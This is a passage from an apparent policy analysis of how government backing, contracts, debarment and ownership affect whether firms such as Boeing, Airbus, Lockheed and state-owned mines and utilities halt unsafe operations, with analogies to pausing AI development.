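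Shareholders, however, did bear losses. Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, and its sale of new shares reduced existing shareholders' stake in the company. The MAX was not the only cause of these losses, since the pandemic, a strike and trouble on other programmes also contributed. Still, Boeing's experience would give a manager little reason to expect the state to fully compensate shareholders after a disaster.

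The government shielded Boeing from a trial but not from most of its financial losses. Those losses did not make the company safe. Boeing had already lost billions of dollars when the door plug failed, almost five years after the second crash. Fear of losing money may not make a company stop if its managers underestimate the danger or cannot control their factories.

Regulators could restrict Boeing without its consent because they had the legal power to ground its aircraft and limit its output. The FAA used that power in 2024, even though Boeing was a national champion that was already losing money and facing a possible criminal case. State backing did not prevent a firm limit, but the FAA acted this quickly only after two earlier crashes had killed 346 people.

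## What do Airbus's state loans and safety recalls show?

For decades, France, Germany, Britain and Spain lent money to Airbus, Boeing's European rival, under written terms that made the governments share the loss if a new airliner failed. Boeing had no such arrangement. European authorities can also ground Airbus's aircraft. Airbus's history therefore offers some evidence on whether a state that shares a company's losses becomes reluctant to stop it.

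### How launch aid works

Launch aid is a government loan for developing a particular aircraft. The manufacturer repays it through a levy on each aircraft delivered. A paper from Japan's trade ministry, METI (2012), describes launch aid as low-interest lending that the manufacturer need not repay if sales fall short of a set number. An ordinary lender would require repayment regardless of sales.

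An invented example shows what difference this makes. An aircraft costs €10 billion to develop. The company pays €6 billion and the state lends €4 billion, to be recovered through a levy of €10 million on each of the first 400 aircraft. Each aircraft earns the company €30 million before the levy, and the company is equally likely to sell 500 or 100. Leaving out interest, the results in billions of euros are:

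| | Sells 500 | Sells 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with an ordinary loan | +5 | −7 | −1 |
| Company with launch aid | +5 | −4 | +0.5 |
| State that gave launch aid | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

The company does not build the aircraft with an ordinary loan, because it expects to lose money. Launch aid changes that decision because the state absorbs €3 billion of the loss if sales are poor. This is a soft budget constraint set by contract. Unlike an implicit guarantee, it limits the state's loss to the amount it lent.

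Launch aid also gives the state a reason to keep a weak programme going. Suppose sales are poor and discounts cut the company's earnings to €6 million per aircraft. After paying the €10 million levy, the company loses €4 million on each one, so it wants to close the production line. The state has recovered €1 billion and would get nothing more if the line closed. If the state halves the levy to €5 million, the company makes a small profit and continues, and the state collects €250 million from the next 50 aircraft. The state does better by easing its terms, as the bank does by finishing a bad project, and a company that foresees this will worry less about poor sales.

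Launch aid makes a safety halt somewhat easier to afford, because a company that stops deliveries owes no levy until it resumes, whereas a bank would still expect its instalments. But the state's income stops too, which gives it a reason to want deliveries to restart.

### The trade dispute

The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about European support for Airbus in 2004. It alleged more than 300 separate subsidies over almost forty years, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO EC – Aircraft Panel and Appellate Body Reports on Subsidies to Airbus*. In May 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the central finding that launch aid for models from the A300 to the A380 had caused "serious prejudice" to American interests, according to the official summary quoted by beSpacific.

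The European Union then had to withdraw the subsidies or remove their harmful effects. It listed 36 steps it said it had taken. In 2016 a compliance panel found that only two amounted to action, according to the trade scholar Osamu Umeshima's *EC 及びその一部加盟国*. The panel concluded that Airbus could not have launched the A350, a later long-range airliner, without the earlier aid, 50skyshades' *WTO EU failed to comply with Airbus subsidy remedies* reports. Airbus emphasised other parts of the ruling and said that Europe needed to make only limited changes.

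The A350 finding is the best evidence that launch aid changed what Airbus built. The A350 has sold well, so the finding does not show that the aid led Airbus to build a bad aircraft. Dewatripont and Maskin noted that a generous funder may finance slow but profitable projects that stricter lenders would reject. The panel also did not examine whether the aid made Airbus less careful about safety.

In 2019, 15 years after the complaint, the WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods. A year later it let the EU impose tariffs on $4 billion of American goods in a parallel case about Boeing, according to Air Freight News. In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years and said they intended any financing for large airliners to be on market terms.

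The truce has outlasted its five-year term but is under strain. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1549* (2026) extended the European tariff suspension indefinitely from 11 July 2026, on the grounds that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs. Two days before that regulation took effect, President Trump declared imports of commercial aircraft and engines a threat to national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Commercial Aircraft, Jet Engines, and Aircraft and Engine Parts* (2026) ordered negotiations but imposed no tariffs.

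The dispute then returned to Airbus's borrowing. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced €3 billion of financing for Airbus. On 26 October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called it the bank's "largest loan ever", said his office had received no details, and warned that it might violate the truce (Rogelberg, 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). An EU spokesperson replied that the loan met the truce's terms and "is not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program" (Naharnet, 2026, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*). Neither side had reimposed tariffs by late October. The economist Zhao Yongsheng saw almost no chance that they would, and thought the US was complaining to gain leverage in wider trade talks (interviewed in Gao, 2026, *空客获30亿欧元贷款惹怒美方*).

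If the loan is on market terms, Airbus must repay it however its aircraft sell, so it does little to shield the company from poor sales. The Americans cannot check the terms without seeing the contract. Governments that agreed to limit support for AI developers would have the same difficulty, because a below-market loan can look identical to a commercial one to anyone who hasn't seen the contract.

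### The end of the A380

Launch aid helped fund the A380, the world's largest airliner, which failed commercially. The four governments lent more than €3.3 billion to develop it, according to Bloomberg's *European taxpayers face hard landing from Airbus A380's demise*. The aircraft reached the market late, in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. Sales slowed, and engine makers were already improving the engines for smaller, more efficient rivals, according to Euronews' *Airbus A380 from European dream to white elephant* (2019).

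The governments eased their loan terms before the A380 programme ended. AJOT's *Airbus super jumbo sheds financial weight in new state aid deal* reports that a restructured loan agreement gave Airbus room to cut production to six aircraft a year if necessary. Tom Enders, then Airbus's chief executive, said that the deal benefited the governments too and "helps us to carry on" with the programme. This is close to what we would expect from the example of the halved levy. However, Airbus kept the details confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the governments gave up.

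In February 2019 the airline Emirates cut its order from 162 aircraft to 123. That left Airbus with too few orders to continue, and it announced that it would end production despite the new terms. It put the shutdown costs at €463 million, with about €1 billion of government loans forgiven, according to DW's *Airbus scraps production of A380 superjumbo*. Airbus's share price rose 4.5% on the day of the announcement.

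Germany, however, had recovered only a third of its €942 million A380 loan and was reportedly considering a claim for the rest, according to DW's *German taxpayers may lose on A380 loan* (2019). Rinke, Hummel and Shalal (2019) reported that the economy ministry had confirmed it was discussing the outstanding €600 million with Airbus. It is not clear whether Germany recovered any of that money. Enders called the loans a "risk partnership" in which governments had accepted that they would lose money if the aircraft failed, according to City A.M.'s *Airbus only wins four aircraft orders in first two months of 2019*.

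Enders had a point, because a lender whose repayment depends on sales has accepted the risk that sales will be poor. The A380 also shows that a state-backed programme can end. Airbus closed the programme when customers stopped ordering, and launch aid made closing it cheaper because the company did not have to repay everything it had borrowed. But this was a commercial decision about an aircraft that few airlines wanted, not a safety halt to one that was selling well.

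### The rescue of the A400M

Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Turkey were both backers and customers of the A400M, a military transport aircraft. They had ordered it at a fixed price, so Airbus should have had to pay for any overrun. Problems with the new engines and their control software put the programme years behind schedule and far over budget. The delays gave the customers the right to cancel, and Airbus warned that it could not continue on the agreed terms.

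In 2010 the governments chose a rescue worth billions of euros. They agreed to pay a higher price and waive penalties for late delivery. They also advanced money, effectively launch aid, that Airbus would repay through a levy on export sales. France received the first aircraft in 2013, several years late.

The governments had practical reasons not to cancel. Their existing transport aircraft were ageing, and the obvious replacements were American. Several of the countries that would have had to vote for cancellation shared the work, so each would have lost jobs. The governments had also paid Airbus large sums in advance, and recovering that money during a recession would have hurt a company they wanted to protect.

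Neither side could afford to enforce the fixed price, but Airbus still took losses. In 2018 alone it took a charge of €436 million on the A400M, according to the Daily Herald, almost as much as its charge for ending the A380 that year. From this record, a manager could reasonably expect the state to save an important programme, but not to make it profitable.

### When the aircraft were unsafe

The same governments behaved differently after an A400M crashed in May 2015. The aircraft lost power in most of its engines during a test flight near Seville, and most of the crew died. The engine control software had been missing data it needed since it was installed. Britain, Germany, Turkey and Malaysia suspended flights of their A400Ms, but France kept its aircraft available for urgent operations.

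Three of the four countries that stopped flying had helped to rescue the programme five years earlier. Their stake in its success evidently did not prevent them from grounding the aircraft as a precaution, at least briefly. They had few A400Ms in service and could use other transport aircraft, so stopping caused them little disruption. France chose differently, plausibly because its military needed the aircraft.

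A much larger test came in November 2025. A month earlier, an A320 flown by the American airline JetBlue had suddenly lost altitude, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by a flight-control computer. On 28 November it told airlines to fix the fault on thousands of A320-family aircraft, a large part of the worldwide fleet. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive requiring the fix before an aircraft carried passengers again.

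For most aircraft, engineers only had to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Others needed new hardware, which took longer. Airlines cancelled some flights over a busy travel weekend but fixed most of the fleet within days.

The A320 family is Airbus's most important product and the recall affected airlines around the world, but neither fact delayed it. Airbus deserves some of the credit, since it identified the fault and warned its customers without waiting for a fatal crash, whereas the 737 MAX kept flying even after one.

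EASA's directive made the correction compulsory, so it did not depend on Airbus's goodwill or each airline's judgement. An airline might save money by ignoring a company's advice, but ignoring the directive would mean flying illegally. EASA also did not need approval from the governments that had lent to Airbus. This separation seems to be the main difference between the rescues and the recall. When the A380 and A400M ran into trouble, ministers could weigh jobs, military needs and money already spent, and then change the terms. The A320 decision was made by a safety agency, and the law set out what would follow.

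The 2015 suspensions fit this explanation less well. Those aircraft were military, so each government made its own decision instead of following a single regulator, and the decisions varied.

The recall was also far less disruptive than a long halt. A three-day stop is about 1/200 the length of the MAX's 20-month grounding, and Airbus had a working fix from the start. Nobody knows whether EASA would ground Europe's best-selling airliner for a year while Airbus looked for a fix, or whether European governments would let it. An AI developer that withdraws a model for a few days to repair a known fault is in a similar position to Airbus in 2025. Halting the training of a more capable model, with no fix in sight, would be much harder.

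### An "Airbus for AI"

Several proposals treat Airbus as a model for countries that cannot compete on their own with American and Chinese AI developers. The most detailed, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), proposes that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain combine their national laboratories and companies into one "Public AI Company" that would build and sell frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also cites Airbus as a precedent, alongside the physics laboratory CERN.

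Tan and colleagues propose copying Airbus's pooled resources and state finance, but not its launch aid. Governments would promise to buy the company's services, and could also take shares in it and give its national members privileged access to public data and computing. A promise to buy protects the company's sales, whereas a levy loan makes the government share the loss when sales fail.

The proposal does not copy the safety oversight. Independent audits and a possible "National AI Utility Commission" appear only in an appendix, as ideas for countries that choose to run their part of the company as a public utility. The regulator is still "to-be-determined". Tan and colleagues' table comparing the two industries lists regulation as a barrier for new aircraft makers in the 1960s but not for AI developers. They present this as a description of the market, but it also means an AI company would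 lack something Airbus had from its first airliner, an authority that could refuse to let the product into service.

They do recognise the danger of a project that governments are unwilling to end, and recommend clear milestones and a "structured shutdown" if the company fails to grow or deliver. This covers only commercial failure, so a dangerous model that sold well would not trigger it. Even after a commercial failure, the participating governments would have to shut the company down after years of investment, with their own laboratories and staff at stake. The A400M's customers paid more rather than use their contractual right to cancel in much the same circumstances.

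## Can a government punish a defence contractor it needs?

The A400M's customers had a right to make Airbus pay for overruns but gave it up because they needed the aircraft. American defence officials often face the same choice. They can hold a contractor to a fixed price, refuse faulty equipment, or bar the company from new contracts. Penalties like these would support a promise to pause only if the developer believed the government would impose them. The experience of Lockheed and Boeing suggests officials are much more likely to impose penalties when another company can supply what they need.

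### Lockheed in 1971

In 1965 Lockheed won a contract to build the C-5A, a large military transport aircraft. A single fixed-price contract covered development and production, with binding guarantees on cost, schedule and performance, according to GAO's *C-5A Wing Modification* (1982), a review by Congress's auditors. The Air Force's selection board had unanimously preferred Boeing, but Lockheed bid about $300 million less.

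The design was too heavy, and Lockheed saved weight by making the wings thinner than the contract required. In February 1967 the Air Force gave the company 30 days to meet its performance guarantees or produce a plan to meet them, and warned that it might otherwise end the contract. Lockheed formed a team to write plans, and the Air Force withdrew the threat. The Air Force's advisers also suggested testing the structure earlier, but Lockheed said the production schedule didn't allow it.

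By late 1968 the projected overrun had reached $2 billion. The Pentagon bought 81 aircraft instead of the 115 the contract had set terms for. In early 1971 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told Lockheed to accept a fixed loss of $200 million or go to court, and said he could find "no precedent" for paying a company during such a lawsuit, according to Time's *Lockheed's Rough Ride with Rolls-Royce*. Lockheed took the loss, and in return the Pentagon agreed to reimburse its other costs and freed it from liability for defects in aircraft it had already delivered.

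Within four months, two test wings failed. The Air Force could have refused further aircraft or stopped production, but it kept accepting them because it would have to pay for the repair either way and believed it needed the C-5A soon. Only Lockheed had the skills and facilities to design the repair on schedule, so it won that work too, with profits of over $150 million. The whole repair programme cost $1.5 billion for 77 aircraft, or nearly $20 million each.

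The Air Force had also overlooked that Lockheed was still legally obliged to do much of the repair without a fee, according to GAO's *C-5A Wing Modification Program* (1983). By the time of the report, the Air Force had signed new contracts, and the auditors saw no legal way to avoid paying.

Lockheed was meanwhile running out of cash. It had spent $900 million on a new airliner, the TriStar, and the British company making the engines, Rolls-Royce, had collapsed. Lockheed's banks would lend no more unless the government guaranteed the loans. According to Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*, supporters of a guarantee cited Lockheed's own estimate that its failure would eliminate 60,000 jobs, and said that suppliers, airlines and banks might lose $1 billion. They also argued that other countries subsidised their aircraft makers. Packard testified for the guarantee but warned against the "precedent"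 of helping "any company that gets into trouble", Time reported. The House approved the guarantee by 192 votes to 189. The Senate passed it by 49 to 48, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 164*.

U.S. Congress' *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971) let the government guarantee up to $250 million in loans on strict terms. A borrower had to pay a fee and open its accounts to auditors, and it could not normally pay dividends on its common stock until it had repaid the loans. A government board could block sales of the borrower's assets, and had to demand management changes if imprudence had caused the borrower's trouble. These conditions protected the government's money, but none concerned the safety of what the borrower built.

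Lockheed was the only company to apply. Its guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in 1974, and the company ended the arrangement in October 1977. Staats (1978), in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, reported net earnings for the Treasury of $30.5 million. Lockheed paid $26.5 million in fees, about 11% of its peak borrowing. The Treasury's earnings do not show that the guarantee was fairly priced, because Congress could not have known in 1971 that the company would recover.

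Within a few months, the government had made Lockheed accept a $200 million loss and agreed to guarantee $250 million of its loans. The loss punished Lockheed, but it also weakened a company that the government wanted to keep in business. Similarly, a fine large enough to endanger an AI developer could also make a rescue more likely.

### The power to bar a company

The American government can also refuse a company new work. Officials may suspend a contractor while an investigation or court case continues, or debar it for a fixed period, usually after a conviction or a finding of misconduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that some laws make exclusion compulsory for particular offences. But under the general contracting rules, officials who have grounds to exclude a company can choose not to, and can instead sign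 an agreement with it about its future conduct. The rules also forbid them to use exclusion purely as punishment, since its purpose is to protect the government from unreliable suppliers. An excluded company's existing contracts normally continue.

An agency can also make exceptions for a company it has barred. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026), in force since February 2026, lets defence agencies deal with such a company for a "compelling reason". The first example it lists is that no other company can provide the goods or services. Urgency and national defence needs also qualify. A sole supplier can therefore predict that a ban would probably not cover its most important product.

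### Boeing's launch suspension

In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that built and launched rockets. Boeing employees had held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during a 1998 competition for satellite launches. (Lockheed had by then merged with another company to form Lockheed Martin.) The Air Force granted three waivers while the suspension was in force:

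| Date | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | Further launches of GPS navigation satellites | $56.7 million |
| September 2003 | Launch of one spy satellite from California | Not announced with the award |
| August 2004 | Preparations for four GPS launches | $54 million |

The journalist Tim Furniss reported the first award, and Spacetoday.net covered the third in *Air Force grants waiver for Boeing GPS launches* (2004). The second is the most revealing because it came from a batch of four launches. The Air Force disqualified Boeing from the other three and planned to give them to Lockheed Martin, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing's Delta 4 rocket wins NRO launch order* (2003). It kept Boeing for the remaining launch because that satellite had to launch from the West Coast, where Lockheed Martin had no launch pad, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal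 despite ongoing suspension* (2003). The offence, the company and the officials were the same for all four launches, but Lockheed Martin could carry out only three of them.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Flying in the Face of Reason*, published that October, was too harsh in complaining that the government could not enforce its own suspension. The Air Force also cut Boeing's launches under an earlier award from 19 to 12, according to Spaceflight Now's *U.S. Air Force announces inquiry results*, and gave the other seven to Lockheed Martin. With the three from the later batch, Boeing lost ten launches. Officials had expected the suspension to last two to three months, but it lasted 20, the longest ever for a major defence contractor, according to Jablonski in *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*.

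To become less dependent on Boeing, the Air Force also said it would help Lockheed Martin build a $220 million launch pad on the West Coast. The pad would not be ready for the 2005 launch, which is why Boeing got the waiver. A government that wants its threats believed has to pay for an alternative supplier years before it needs one.

The Air Force lifted Boeing's suspension in March 2005 on the condition that the company accept an outside compliance officer, and it could suspend Boeing again if prosecutors indicted the company. The acting Air Force secretary, Peter Teets, called it "imperative that we have two proven launch systems", according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. A permanent ban would have left Lockheed Martin as the only supplier, and the Air Force would have struggled to punish Lockheed Martin. The two companies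 combined their launch businesses anyway in 2006, and the Air Force depended on the joint company to launch its largest satellites until SpaceX qualified to compete in 2015.

The government did not own Boeing or Lockheed, so ownership cannot explain why it had difficulty punishing them. Suppose that enforcing a ban is worth 20 to the government, because other contractors will behave better. The government enforces the ban if a competitor can take over at an extra cost of 5, but grants a waiver if replacing the company would cost 50. If the government owned shares in the company, it would also lose money when their value fell, but for a small stake that would usually matter less than the lack of a replacement.

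### Are large contractors barred less often?

Critics argue that the largest contractors are "too big to debar". *FCPA Sanctions*, a law article on foreign bribery, says officials avoid barring them because the government depends on a few large companies, and a ban would eliminate jobs and leave fewer bidders. POGO's *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002) describes a General Electric division that pleaded guilty to diverting millions of dollars in military aid and was suspended for five days.

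*Suspension and debarment*, which Amey wrote shortly after Boeing's suspension ended, reports that none of the 43,000 people and businesses then barred from federal contracts was a large contractor. Chance could explain this, because there are few large contractors. If officials barred 1% of all companies regardless of size, they would on average bar one of the largest 100, and would often bar none. Amey also counts 280 cases of proven or alleged misconduct among the ten largest contractors between 1990 and 2003, which makes the absence harder to explain by chance, although large companies sign far more contracts and so have more opportunities to break the rules. A proper test would compare how officials treated large and small companies that had committed similar offences.

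Share prices offer indirect evidence. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) found that share prices fell on average after press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in military procurement. They fell significantly less for the 100 largest defence contractors than for others, even allowing for company size. Investors evidently expected the news to cost major contractors less, perhaps because they thought officials would be lenient or because large contractors can, according to POGO, afford better lawyers.

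### Buying the F-35 before testing ended

A government can also punish a supplier by refusing its product, which is the nearest equivalent to blocking the release of an AI model. Refusing is harder once the government has agreed to buy the product before knowing whether it works. Defence officials call this practice concurrency, meaning that production begins before testing is finished. It can deliver weapons sooner, but a fault found late has to be corrected in every unit already built. In an early example, the Air Force had accepted 40 C-5A aircraft before it had enough test data to recognise the problem with their wings.

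Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter repeated the pattern on a larger scale. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) urged the Pentagon to complete developmental testing before making significant new investments. Five years later, an auditors' report quoted by Defense One (2022) warned that the programme was risking expensive repairs by buying up to 152 aircraft a year before completing operational testing. A third of all planned F-35s could arrive before the tests ended, according to Defense News' *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete*. By May 2024 the programme had delivered over 990 aircraft and, by GAO's calculation, had cost $209 billion more than originally planned.

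In July 2023 the Pentagon eventually stopped accepting F-35s fitted with a new set of computers and displays, because their software was not ready. Lockheed Martin kept building the jets, and by May 2024 it was running out of places to park them, according to Air Force Times' *Lockheed running out of parking space amid F-35 delays, says watchdog* (2024). The refusal lasted a year, until the Pentagon agreed to take jets without combat-ready software and use them only for training, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*.

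The penalties were mild. Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its 2024 F-35s late, by an average of 238 days, according to GAO. Contractors still kept millions of dollars in fees meant to reward on-time delivery, Task & Purpose reported. The Pentagon had also accepted parts that did not meet specifications in every batch since 2018, on the understanding that the company would correct them later, according to The Edge Singapore.

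Still, the Pentagon held out for a year against the only company that makes the F-35. It could wait because it had hundreds of earlier F-35s to fly. The same might apply to AI. A government that already uses a capable model loses less from a delay to the next one than from losing the model it has, unless a foreign rival is about to overtake it.

### Do harder terms make products safer?

Boeing's KC-46 aerial refuelling aircraft shows that the government can sometimes hold a major contractor to a fixed price. Boeing won the contract in 2011 by underbidding Airbus's parent company, and the contract capped the Air Force's share of development costs at $4.9 billion. Boeing has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the programme. The Air Force had converted Lockheed's contract in 1971 but did not convert Boeing's. It had less reason to, because Boeing had a large airliner business and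 could raise money elsewhere.

The fixed price protected taxpayers, but it did not produce a sound aircraft. The Air Force began accepting KC-46s in January 2019 even though the cameras used to guide the refuelling boom did not work properly, so the boom could scrape the aircraft being refuelled. It stopped deliveries twice in the next few months after inspectors found tools and debris inside the planes. It also withheld part of the price to make Boeing correct the defects, but in April 2020 it released about $880 million of that money to help the company through the pandemic.

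Strict terms may even have made the C-5A less safe. Lockheed had guaranteed the aircraft's weight as well as its price, and thinner wings helped it get closer to the guaranteed weight. The Air Force had also reduced its supervision, reasoning that a company responsible for the whole result needed less of it. GAO concluded in 1982 that combining fixed prices with government non-interference during development had reduced both sides' flexibility.

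The more useful reform after the C-5A was the Air Force's requirement that contractors simulate at least one full lifetime of wear on an aircraft's structure before it decides on production. At that point the Air Force has bought few aircraft and can still realistically refuse to go ahead. The equivalent for AI would be to require safety tests before a developer begins its next large training run, when neither the company nor the government has yet spent money on the run or come to rely on its result.

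### How many AI suppliers does a government have?

The US government has more choice in AI than it had in these cases. David Sacks counts at least five leading AI developers, whereas the Air Force had two companies that could launch its largest satellites in 2003, and only one that could repair the C-5A on schedule. A threat to stop buying from a single AI developer is therefore fairly credible, and the government has already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses.

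However, the government has less choice than it would seem from the number of developers. An agency that has built its software around one company's model and cleared it for secret work may need months to replace it. And if all the developers break the same safety rule at once, as they might in a close race, officials could enforce the rule only by doing without new models from any of them.

Competition also makes it easier for a government to punish a company for pausing. If one of five developers stops training on safety grounds, officials who want progress can move their contracts to the other four. A sole supplier could stop without losing its customer, much as Boeing kept the California launch. Having several suppliers helps a government enforce a pause it supports, but weakens a developer that wants to pause against the government's wishes.

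## Do state-owned companies stop when their operations are dangerous?

A government that owns a company usually also writes its safety rules, collects its profits and pays for its losses, whereas a government that needs a contractor can try to find another one. In the model of who pays for a pause, the managers of a fully state-owned company mostly did what the state wanted. We can test this result on power stations, waterworks and mines, because states own some of them and private investors own others that do similar work.

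### Violations and fines at public utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, the study followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it examined 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of them. The study allowed for differences such as a facility's past violations and the income of the surrounding county.

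Public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones. Public ownership raised a power plant's or hospital's chance of breaking a clean air rule in a given year by about one percentage point, or 9% of the average. It raised the chance of a serious violation by a similar amount, which was 20% of the average because serious violations are rarer. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples on time or to report problems. Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring the better test of management, because health violations depend partly on how clean the source water was. Monitoring also matters more for a promise to pause, because outsiders can verify a pause only if the company reports honestly.

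Regulators were also more lenient with public facilities. A public power plant or hospital that broke clean air rules was about 20% less likely to be fined than a private one. Public facilities were also slightly less likely to receive other penalties, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute both results to politics. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public one must persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. A fine on a public agency takes money from the public the regulator is meant to protect, and closing the agency is rarely realistic. The agency may also have allies in the legislature who can overturn a penalty.

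These differences are modest and come mostly from town and county utilities. The federal government owned only 73 of the water utilities and 15 of the power plants. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean air comparison to every large facility, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities were too different to compare. An earlier study of water systems, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its results as broadly consistent with their own.

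### Who inspects a well-connected company?

A company can have close ties to the state without being state-owned. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied worker deaths at 276 companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges, all in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. It counted a company as connected if one of its top managers had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least that rank. From 2008 to 2013, connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies.

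Connected companies were larger and the state owned more of their shares, so the raw gap in death rates is larger than the effect of connections. After adjusting for these differences, Fisman and Wang found that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at unconnected ones. They also found a gap when they compared the same company in years with and without a connected manager. State ownership did not consistently predict deaths in their data, so a manager's personal influence seems to have mattered more.

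The connections seem to have worked by keeping inspectors away. In years without a fatal accident, Fisman and Wang found no press reports of major safety violations at connected companies, while the rate at similar unconnected companies was 4.6%. The numbers are small, so the gap could be chance. In years when workers died, the rate was about 16% for both groups. After a fatal accident, connected companies' share prices fell by as much as 9% relative to those of unconnected companies within 30 trading days. Many of the connected managers left, though most of them found senior jobs elsewhere.

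A simplified version of Fisman and Wang's model shows why a local official might behave this way. Suppose a company that neglects safety has a 20% chance of a fatal accident, which would do 100 units of harm to the official's career. The official's expected loss from doing nothing is 20 units. Inspecting an ordinary company takes 10 units of time and trouble, so inspection is worthwhile. Inspecting a company run by a former mayor takes 30, so the official leaves it alone. If a new rule doubles the career harm from an accident to 200 units, the expected loss rises to 40 and the official inspects both.

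From 2005, some Chinese provinces refused to promote officials who missed their safety targets, and 20 of 31 provinces had adopted this policy by 2014. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (NBER, 2015) reports that death rates then fell by 86% at politically connected companies and by 30% at others. Provinces chose whether to adopt the policy, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Still, the result suggests that officials can supervise powerful companies when their careers depend on it.

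### Safety in China's coal mines

Shaoguang Wang's *Regulating Death at Coalmines* found that in 1990s China, the death rate at small township and village coal mines, many of them private, was almost ten times the rate at state mines. Official figures probably understate the difference, because owners of small mines often concealed deaths. But ownership was not the only difference between the two groups. The small mines also had untrained workers, could not spread the cost of safety equipment over a large output, and often expected the government to close them soon.

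Changes at the state mines over time are more informative. Between 1981 and 1985 the state spent 1.15 billion yuan on their safety equipment. Deaths at the largest state mines fell from 2,183 in 1979 to 978 in 1990. After 1988 the state stopped paying directly for safety, and the mines had to compete with cheaper private coal. From 1996 to 2000 they should have spent 840 million yuan a year on ventilation and preventing explosions, but spent about 400 million. Death rates mostly stopped falling in the 1990s. A soft budget constraint had helped these mines pay for safety, and tightening it gave managers a reason to neglect safety.

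A state can pay for safety at its companies, but it can also demand more output regardless of the danger. In the first eight years after the Communist Party took power in 1949, about 700 miners a year died at China's state mines. The state still owned the mines during the Great Leap Forward, its campaign to industrialise the country within a few years, but its demands on them had changed. Coal output doubled in 1959, when 5,098 miners died, and rose by another 37% in 1960, when 6,036 died.

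*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) uses a change in supervision to separate the inspector's effect from the owner's. In March 1998 the central government handed the largest state mines to the provinces, which managed them and supervised their safety. In February 2001 it took back supervision but left management to the provinces. Across 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005, the mines averaged about 2.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal. The death rate was higher by roughly half that average while the provinces both managed and supervised the mines.

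Coal prices also fell sharply in those years, according to Wang, which gave every mine a reason to spend less on safety. That complicates the comparison over time. But Jia and Nie also found a difference between provinces that a national fall in prices cannot easily explain. During the same three years, the death rate was about twice as high in provinces where the official responsible for safety had been born locally. They assume that local ties made it easier for officials and mine managers to collude.

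Central supervision did not make the state mines safe. An explosion at the Sunjiawan mine killed 214 people in February 2005, and another at the Dongfeng mine killed 171 that November. Both mines had advanced gas alarms and excellent safety rules on paper, according to the Hong Kong labour rights group China Labour Bulletin.

### Reactors sold into the market

If generous funding can pay for safety, a company that depends on sales revenue might neglect it. American nuclear power provides a test. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that let them recover their costs, while the new owners had to accept the market price. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not.

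Safety did not deteriorate at the reactors that changed hands, and it may have improved. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, even though the reactors produced more electricity. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners had more to lose from an accident than a utility that could recover its costs from customers, because they earned nothing from a closed reactor.

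The size of the improvement is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered data and method errors. They found a much smaller effect, and it was no longer significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The sellers were price-regulated utilities, so Hausman's study tests the effect of market exposure, not state ownership. The safer conclusion is that a harder budget constraint did not make these reactors more dangerous.

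Hausman gives two conditions for the result, and both apply to AI. The new owners feared a shutdown only because a strict regulator could impose one. A company that expected to close its plant soon might skip repairs because it would have no future profits to protect, and an AI developer close to bankruptcy would be in a similar position.

These studies measure everyday compliance and accidents. Closing a whole operation is much rarer and more expensive, so the evidence about it comes from individual cases. Two of the largest cases involved state-owned companies that closed reactors before anyone ordered them to.

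### The Tennessee Valley Authority in 1985

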